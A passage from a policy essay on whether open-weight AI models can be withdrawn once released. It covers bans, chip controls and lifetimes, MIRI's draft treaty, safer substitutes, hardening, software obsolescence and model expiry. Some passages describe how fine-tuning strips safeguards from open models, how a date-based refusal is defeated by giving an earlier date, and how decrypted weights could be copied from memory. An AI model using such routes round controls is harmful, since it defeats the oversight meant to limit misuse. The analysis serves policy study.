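MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that criminals still seek, including guns and child abuse images, and that the bans still help. He argues that people would need a site like Hugging Face to download a banned model, or a cloud company to run it, and that American law can reach both. A ban would also push the model into the hidden markets where stolen credit cards are sold, where ordinary users do not want to go.

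MacCarthy's reply is convincing about companies and casual users, but it overstates how much a ban would hinder everyone else. The people who downloaded LLaMA by torrent needed neither Hugging Face nor a cloud company, and small models run on home computers. MacCarthy says the main enforcement problem is companies and computers outside American jurisdiction, and he wants the United States to cooperate with China on it. Until that happens, a national ban would mostly protect against misuse by people who are neither very determined nor well connected abroad. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm such people could do with the model.

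The founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, suggests a stricter test in *Responsibility follows control*, under which a government could block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would. But Özcan and colleagues warn that a government that waits for clear evidence of harm may get it only after the weights are public.

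Both conditions can also apply to a ban on a model already in circulation, but the second becomes much harder to meet. Copies will still exist, and a criminal who loses access to one model can often use another of similar ability. Withdrawing a model reduces the danger only to the extent that it is more useful to criminals than the best model they can still get. Banning one of five equally capable models would therefore burden its lawful users and achieve almost nothing, unless the other four were banned too.

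If a government decides that a general model is too dangerous to leave in use, it should still treat lawful users fairly. Gun owners can reasonably expect the market price for a rifle they bought legally. Most users of an open model paid nothing for the weights, so they would mainly lose the time and money they had spent building on it. A notice period and help switching to another model would be more useful to them than payment for the weights. But notice would also give other people time to make private copies, so the government might have to order public sites to remove the model first and then give existing users a grace period.

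## Chips, hosting services and better substitutes for released models

A government that cannot delete a model's weights can still restrict the resources used to run them. Running a model takes memory to hold the weights, processors to do the arithmetic and electricity to power both, and many users rent all of these from a company. Restricting these resources could make a very large model hard to use at scale, but it would do little to limit the use of a model that fits on a home computer.

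### How much hardware a model needs

The memory a model's weights take up depends on how many numbers, or parameters, they contain and how many bits each one uses:

memory in gigabytes (GB) = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress them to 4 bits with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 120 billion parameters, about the size of gpt-oss-120b, needs 60 GB of memory and fits on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip with 80 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB, or at least seven H100s.

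| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits | 16 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1 | 3 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 1 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 | 32 |

These are minimum figures, because running a model also takes working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Still, seven H100s draw only about 4.9 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles, so an electricity company would not notice them.

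Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Prices partly support this. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the second-hand price of an H100 as $18,500, so the seven needed to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would cost about $130,000. But the team also built a working cluster from 128 discarded V100s, a 2018 Nvidia chip with 16 GB of memory whose price has fallen from $10,000 to $60. Thirty-two V100s could hold the same model and would cost less than $2,000, not counting the computers around them.

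Such a machine would be slow. The cluster produced about 1,500 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second when running a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 37,000 for a $600,000 system of eight new chips. The team also wrote its own software to split a model across so many old chips, so a group willing to accept the slow speed would probably find skill a bigger obstacle than money.

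Better compression and smaller models keep reducing the memory needed to run a capable model. If developers halved the number of parameters needed for a given ability every year, a model as good as today's trillion-parameter ones would fit on a single H100 after three years. Users can also keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. A desktop with 128 GB can hold the 120-billion-parameter model without any AI chip.

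### Checks on clouds, hosts, payments and chips

People rent chips through cloud companies, which could check their identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. It had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips remotely, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

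Identity checks would miss people who own their chips, rent from a foreign company or use a respectable-looking business as a front. They work better against large training runs, which stand out, than against inference. Someone who rents eight chips to run a banned model looks much like thousands of other customers, and checking their identity does not reveal which model they are running.

Hosting companies, which run models for customers or store the files, are easier to regulate than individual users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and leaves it up can become liable. These rules apply to a model only if the model itself is illegal, and most general models are not. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published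 without consent, but it does not cover the models that make them.

Payment companies can put pressure on a host without any new law. Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, tightened its content rules in spring 2025 under pressure from its payment partners. Its card processor cut it off in May anyway because the site still allowed sexual content. In the same month, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. By July, journalists had found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. The pressure changed a large site's rules within weeks, but much of the material moved elsewhere. Such pressure also has no effect on free downloads, and it leaves private companies to decide which lawful content a website can afford to host.

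Governments could also track the chips. The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. Such a rule would cover new chips sold through official channels. The fullest plan for finding other chips is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that today's chips lack tracking software and that owners could refuse to install it. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

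### How long chips last

The chips already sold are a second legacy stock. Unlike weights, they wear out and nobody can copy them at home. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* disputes the common claim that AI chips last three years at most. It traces the claim to an anonymous Google engineer, quoted by an anonymous investor from what looks like a paid interview. It also notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

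The best long record of chip lifetimes comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers its 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI models run on. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the Titan data, counts a first failure in 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22%. The higher GPU total presumably includes replacements. Heat greatly affected survival. According to Goedecke, more than 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions survived six years, compared with a little over 60% in the warmest positions of the same well-cooled section.

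Cao and colleagues recorded eight hardware failures in a year on their cluster, which they describe as an annual failure rate of 6.25%. Only one of the eight was a GPU, and the other seven were ordinary processors and network cards. The team had also tested the old chips and thrown out the weak ones before starting. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports a much higher rate of 9% from a Meta study of its Llama model. These rates give very different half-lives:

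| Hardware | Loss per year | Half-life at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, coolest positions | 1.7% | 39 years |
| Second-hand V100 cluster, all hardware | 6.25% | 11 years |
| Titan, warmest positions in the same section | 8.2% | 8 years |
| Meta's Llama study | 9% | 7 years |

The longer half-lives are doubtful because old chips may start failing faster. But some recorded failures are temporary, and another 50 incidents in the V100 cluster needed only a reset or restart. Large operators also plan for failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), based on two and a half years of errors on another American supercomputer, projects that large systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity.

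When investors argue about a chip's life, they often mean how long it stays profitable. By 2023 the three largest cloud companies were spreading the cost of their servers over six years, according to SiliconANGLE. Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks this is too long. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work per watt, so an old one can cost more to run than it earns.

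A chip that is no longer profitable to run may still work. Data centres that replace their chips after four years can sell the old ones, as they did with many V100s, and the buyers may be much harder to find than the data centres were. Commercial retirement can therefore spread the stock among more owners without reducing it.

Attrition reduces the number of chips only if old ones fail faster than new ones arrive. Cao and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centres in 2023. If 3 million arrived every year and 9% of the stock failed, the stock would settle at about 33 million. Even a limit of one new chip for each broken one would let computing power grow, because Nvidia's B200 does about 18 times as many calculations a second as a V100. A useful limit would have to count computing power as well as chips.

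Even if production stopped entirely, existing chips would take a long time to disappear. At a loss of 9% a year, about 27,000 of a single year's 3 million chips would remain after 50 years. If each had 80 GB of memory, they could run more than 3,800 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Ageing would probably make the real number lower, but chip attrition is clearly better at limiting how many people can use a model than at stopping everyone from using it.

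### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly below the amount used for leading open models in 2025. To enforce the limit, members would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or with more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory, and bring it under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, and governments could also buy chips. Under the draft, a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, because somebody might repair it.

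A buyback suits chips better than weights, because the seller cannot keep a copy. Making more chips to sell to the state would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues note that one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only one firm makes the machines that print them. The draft would track new chips from the factory and allow a yearly limit on production. That limit would leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth, so the draft does not rely on attrition to shrink the stock.

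The draft is far more permissive toward existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the training limit by mid-2025. Many had public weights, and Scher and colleagues consider it "not feasible to prevent people from using them". They would instead ban large modifications, meaning further training that uses more than 10²³ calculations.

Even this would be hard to enforce, judging by the draft's own figures. By its estimate, 16 H100s can perform 10²² calculations in 7.3 days, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the limit for modifications in about 73 days. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computation. The same cluster has more than twice the memory needed to run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Eighty V100s, worth about $4,800, would also stay within the memory limit. The draft could therefore slow the creation of more capable models, but anyone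 with a modest set of chips could still run released ones.

The 16-chip threshold is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate, while those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They expect registering the smallest covered clusters to take until the second year, and do not expect governments ever to register every chip. They acknowledge that if a model could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

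### Costs, surveillance and small models

Most people who rent or own AI chips use them lawfully, so they would bear most of the burden of any control. Scher and colleagues think that moving a small cluster into a monitored data centre is not too onerous because its owner could still use it remotely. This is reasonable for a company that already rents computers, but much less so for a hospital that bought its own to keep patients' records in the building.

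Surveillance is a more serious objection to controls on inference. To find out whether a customer is planning a fraud, a cloud company has to read the customer's requests, and most of the requests it reads will be innocent. Scher and colleagues respond to fears of authoritarianism by arguing that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence could concentrate power far more. That may justify monitoring large training runs, but it is a weak argument for reading everyone's messages to catch misuse of an older model.

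None of these measures would control small models. At 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. Small models are also improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 H100s to train would take less than one H100 three years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally wrong to try. They propose restricting research into more efficient training, which would limit future small models but not affect those already published.

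### Better models for ordinary users

Substitution can work without the state finding anyone's copy. If a newer model works better, most people will switch to it, as owners of CFC refrigerators did when they bought new ones. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This suggests that many users move on quickly, although downloads do not show who stopped using an older model.

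People who want a model because it lacks safeguards will not switch to a safer one. Casper and colleagues report that developers have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A better open model may make matters worse if users can strip its safeguards just as easily, because criminals then gain its extra ability.

A safer substitute would therefore need to lack dangerous knowledge from the start. Developers can filter such material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and one method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. It also seems to work poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language, and may be unsuitable for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.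 At best, filtering would give lawful users a safe replacement while older, unfiltered models remained available to everyone else.

### Protecting the targets

Hardening means making likely targets more resistant, so that a model is less useful to an attacker even if he keeps it forever. Defenders can download a released model too, which gives them one advantage. Suppose an old model can find 100 security flaws in a widely used program. If the program's maker runs the model first and fixes 95 of them, an attacker can use it to find only the other five.

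The advantage depends on speed, because an attacker can start on the day of release, while a hospital or water company may take months to install a fix. People also keep building better tools around old models, so a test done in the first week may underestimate what a model can do a year later. Scher and colleagues expect a dangerous period in which AI can attack important systems that nobody has yet secured. They also argue that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, will be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against.

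Their argument is mainly about future superintelligence and is weaker for a model whose abilities people can test today. For cyberattacks and fraud, hardening seems the most promising response to weights that are already public, because it also protects against small models and foreign copies. Biology is harder because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen. Protection depends more on controlling physical materials, for example by screening DNA orders.

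## Software obsolescence and old model weights

Model weights do not degrade, but the software around them changes quickly. An old model could become unusable because nobody can get it to run, unused because people have moved to other models, or harmless because it can no longer help anyone do serious damage. There is fairly good evidence that many users leave old models quickly. There is little sign that old weights become unusable, and an old model can stay dangerous for years because many of its possible targets barely change.

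### What a weight file needs in order to run

A weight file needs an inference program that can parse its format, read the numbers and carry out the model's calculations in the right order. The program relies on code libraries and a driver, which turn those calculations into instructions for a particular chip. A change to the format, the program, the driver or the chip can therefore stop an old file from working.

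llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, went through several such changes in 2023. On 19 May its developers made a change that broke existing files. The next day TheBloke, a volunteer who compressed models for others to download, uploaded replacements with the note *New GGMLv3 format for breaking llama.cpp change* (2023). In August the developers switched to another format, GGUF, and new versions of llama.cpp refused to open older files. In *invalid magic number*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user describes trying to load a copy of Llama 2, which Meta had released only about five weeks before the switch. The program did not recognise the label at the start of the file and stopped. When the user went back to an earlier version of llama.cpp, the file worked again.

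The programmer KerfuffleV2 also wrote a tool to convert old files to GGUF. In tests on four models, the converted files produced exactly the same text as the originals when given the same random seed. KerfuffleV2's *convert-llama-ggmlv3-to-gguf* (2023) extended the converter to still older files in September. The GGUF specification, *gguf.md*, says developers can add information to the format without breaking existing files, so changes like those of 2023 should become rarer.

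Support for chips has lasted much longer than those early file formats did. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its graphics chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* reported that the next major version would leave out three generations of chips, the oldest from 2014. Nvidia explains that programmers will not be able to build programs for those chips with the new tools. They can still use the old tools, and programs that already work will keep working.

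PyTorch, a library that many AI programs depend on, is following Nvidia in ending support for old chips. PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update* removed support for Maxwell and Pascal chips from its newer builds, and Volta chips followed in version 2.11. But PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* lists an alternative build of the same version that supports all three. The V100s that Cao and colleagues rescued for their cluster are Volta chips, so the cluster could still run that build. The end of support will eventually make it hard to run new models on old chips, but existing models can still run on them with older software.

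Studies of old research code are less encouraging. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trišović, Lau and colleagues, 2022) reran more than 9,000 code files that researchers published with their data. Of these, 74% failed, and 56% still failed after the team automatically corrected some common problems. *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) attempted about 864,000 runs of notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Only 24% finished without an error, and 4% gave the original results.

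Both teams reran the code automatically, so a patient person could probably have repaired many of the failures. A popular model is more likely to stay usable than one researcher's script, because thousands of people want it to work and will share a fix. A little-known model in an unusual format is more likely to become unusable. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on old model weights.

### Keeping old models running

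The simplest precaution is to store the old software with the weights. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so that later updates do not affect them. It still uses the computer's own graphics driver and may fail if that driver no longer supports the chip. An emulator imitates the old machine itself in software, but usually runs much more slowly. Many models can also run on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip.

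Another option is to write a new inference program. This can be a small job, because most of a model's complexity is in its weights. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote llama2.c, an inference program for Llama 2, in about 700 lines of code. Some inference programs are much longer because they support many models and chips and have to run fast.

AI coding tools now make it practical to rewrite far larger programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines of code took 11 days. Sumner thought a small team would have needed a full year.

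Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns, then tried the method on three of Bun's 1,448 files. For the full job, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the code and not the reasoning behind it. Sumner watched for recurring mistakes and changed the instructions that caused them. The work continued until the new version passed Bun's existing tests.

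Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and the year is only his estimate. Rewrites do tend to overrun, though. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a nine-month plan can easily take 18 months or more because people keep adding features to the old version. Some outside evidence also suggests that the new version works. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) found it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his own computer.

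The rewrite depended heavily on Bun's tests, which made about a million checks and worked in any programming language. Much old software has no comparable tests. An inference program is easier to check, because a correct replacement should give the same or nearly the same output as the original for the same prompt and seed. KerfuffleV2 tested the converted files this way. Anyone who still has the old program, or a record of its output, can therefore tell whether an AI tool has rewritten it correctly.

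### How quickly users leave

Better AI makes old models easier to keep running, but it also gives most people less reason to use them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two open models from around the beginning of 2025, lost ground quickly on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, put their share of open-model tokens at 75.6% in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026. If the share fell at a constant rate over those seven months, then

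half-life = 7 × ln 2 / ln(75.6 / 31.1) ≈ 5.5 months

Even the fastest estimate for registered American machine guns was 47 years. But the DeepSeek figure measures a share of a growing market. If total open-model traffic on OpenRouter grew 2.4 times over those months, people used DeepSeek's models as much in January as in June. The chart behind the figures also groups models by developer, so newer DeepSeek models may hide a faster decline in the two old ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) puts OpenRouter's share of the world's AI tokens at only about 2%.

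Use of Meta's open models on OpenRouter seems to have fallen even faster, from 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most popular open models each month, though, so some use may have continued. Llama remained the basis for about 10% of new modified models on Hugging Face, although Meta had released little in the previous year.

By May 2026, one version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, had been downloaded 152.4 million times, more than any other model of similar size. This is a running total, so it cannot fall even if everyone stops using the model. Repeated downloads inflate it, while a company that downloads the model once and serves it to thousands of customers may add only one. The total excludes downloads from other sites, and nobody records when an owner deletes a copy.

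Popularity rankings also do not show how many copies of old models remain, because a model that drops off a list stays on the computers of everyone who saved it. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the site's list of the 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next, far more than in a comparable library of ordinary software.

Scientists also seem to be switching models faster. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them, defining a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. Models released in 2019 took about four years to reach peak use, compared with about 18 months for those released in 2023.

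Part of this shortening could be an illusion, because Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, which removes the recent ones most likely to last. She found a similar trend when she required a longer record for each model, so the exclusion probably does not explain all of the shortening. Citations also miss models that researchers use routinely without mentioning them.

Some users have good reasons to stay with an old model. A company, for example, may already have tested it and adjusted its own software to suit it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that older versions of Qwen and DeepSeek still received requests after newer ones came out. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that two closed models still had about 40% of certain groups of early users after five months, although most groups left much faster.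 Some DeepSeek users left and then came back.

A half-life of 5.5 months would reduce use to about 5% of its starting level in two years. The decline would probably slow before then, because the users with the least reason to stay leave first, as in a gun collection program. Unlike a neglected gun, which may rust, unused model files stay intact, so people can return to them later.

### Old models and unpatched targets

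An old model should become less useful for hacking as people fix the flaws it can find, though people are often slow to install the fixes. Its knowledge also becomes outdated, because its training data contain nothing about programs or flaws that appeared later.

Old malware has stayed dangerous because some computers never receive the available fixes. WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it used. In August 2018 a variant disrupted production at the chipmaker TSMC. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) tracked repairs of a flaw that exposed private data on secure websites. Repairs levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months after the flaw was announced.

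AI software has the same problem. Ollama is a popular program for running open models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year to find publicly reachable Ollama servers. They checked five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later upgraded to a fixed one. Security improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Some servers may have changed address, so the true upgrade rate could be higher.

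These servers also weaken attempts to control models through chips. Ollama does not ask for a password by default, so a stranger who finds an exposed server may be able to run models on its owner's hardware. The number of exposed servers rose from 10,473 to 16,059 over the year.

A model may age more slowly than malware, because users can give it new information. WannaCry's method worked only on computers with a particular flaw, but a user can paste a description of a new flaw into a model's prompt. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, 11 of which became public after its training data ended. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the 15 when given their public descriptions and 7% when not. With descriptions, it exploited 82% of the 11 newer flaws.

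The test was small, and GPT-4 was a closed model. None of the open models tested exploited any of the flaws, so a good description of a flaw is not enough if the model is too weak. But the test is little evidence that a capable model becomes harmless once its training data are out of date.

A better prompt can also improve an old model's performance without adding any new facts. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems. This raised one model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%, though its weights stayed the same. Gains this large cannot continue indefinitely, and many newer models already reason in steps without being prompted to.

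Some harms do not depend on software flaws. A fraudulent message can work as long as people believe it, and an old image generator can produce abuse images as well as it did when it was released. Criminals may abandon an old model for a better one, but the old one can still do harm.

### Can a developer make a model expire?

Companies sometimes make software obsolete on purpose. Flash once ran many of the web's games and animations. Adobe ended support for it at the end of 2020, and from 12 January 2021 recent versions would not play Flash content. The main browsers also dropped Flash, and most people lost access almost at once. But companies could still allow chosen sites through a settings file, and people with older versions could avoid the block. Volunteers also wrote Ruffle, an emulator that plays many Flash files in a modern browser.

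Controls in a driver can fail as well. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card designed to run slowly when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying cards that it wanted gamers to have. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit. Miners later found ways around the limit on other cards, and in 2022 NiceHash released software that it said removed the restriction completely. A driver that blocked a particular old model would probably be even easier to defeat, since users could change the model's file slightly or return to an earlier driver.

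An expiry date is hard to enforce on model weights. The usual formats store numbers and labels, so the file itself cannot check the date. An inference program can, but anyone with its source code can remove the check. A developer could encrypt the weights and make the program request a key each month, but the computer would still have to decrypt the weights to use them, and a skilled owner could copy them from its memory. Special chips might prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights out of the owner's reach, but a model that runs only on such chips would hardly count as open-weight.

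Developers could instead train a model to refuse requests after a certain date. The model has no clock and gets the date from its user or the surrounding software, so the user could give an earlier one. Further training might also remove the refusal, as it already removes other safeguards from open models.

Expiry is much easier to enforce if users never receive the weights. The provider of a closed model can switch off the service, although that also cuts off lawful users. Trišović points out that researchers can keep running archived open weights indefinitely but lose access to a closed model when the company withdraws it.
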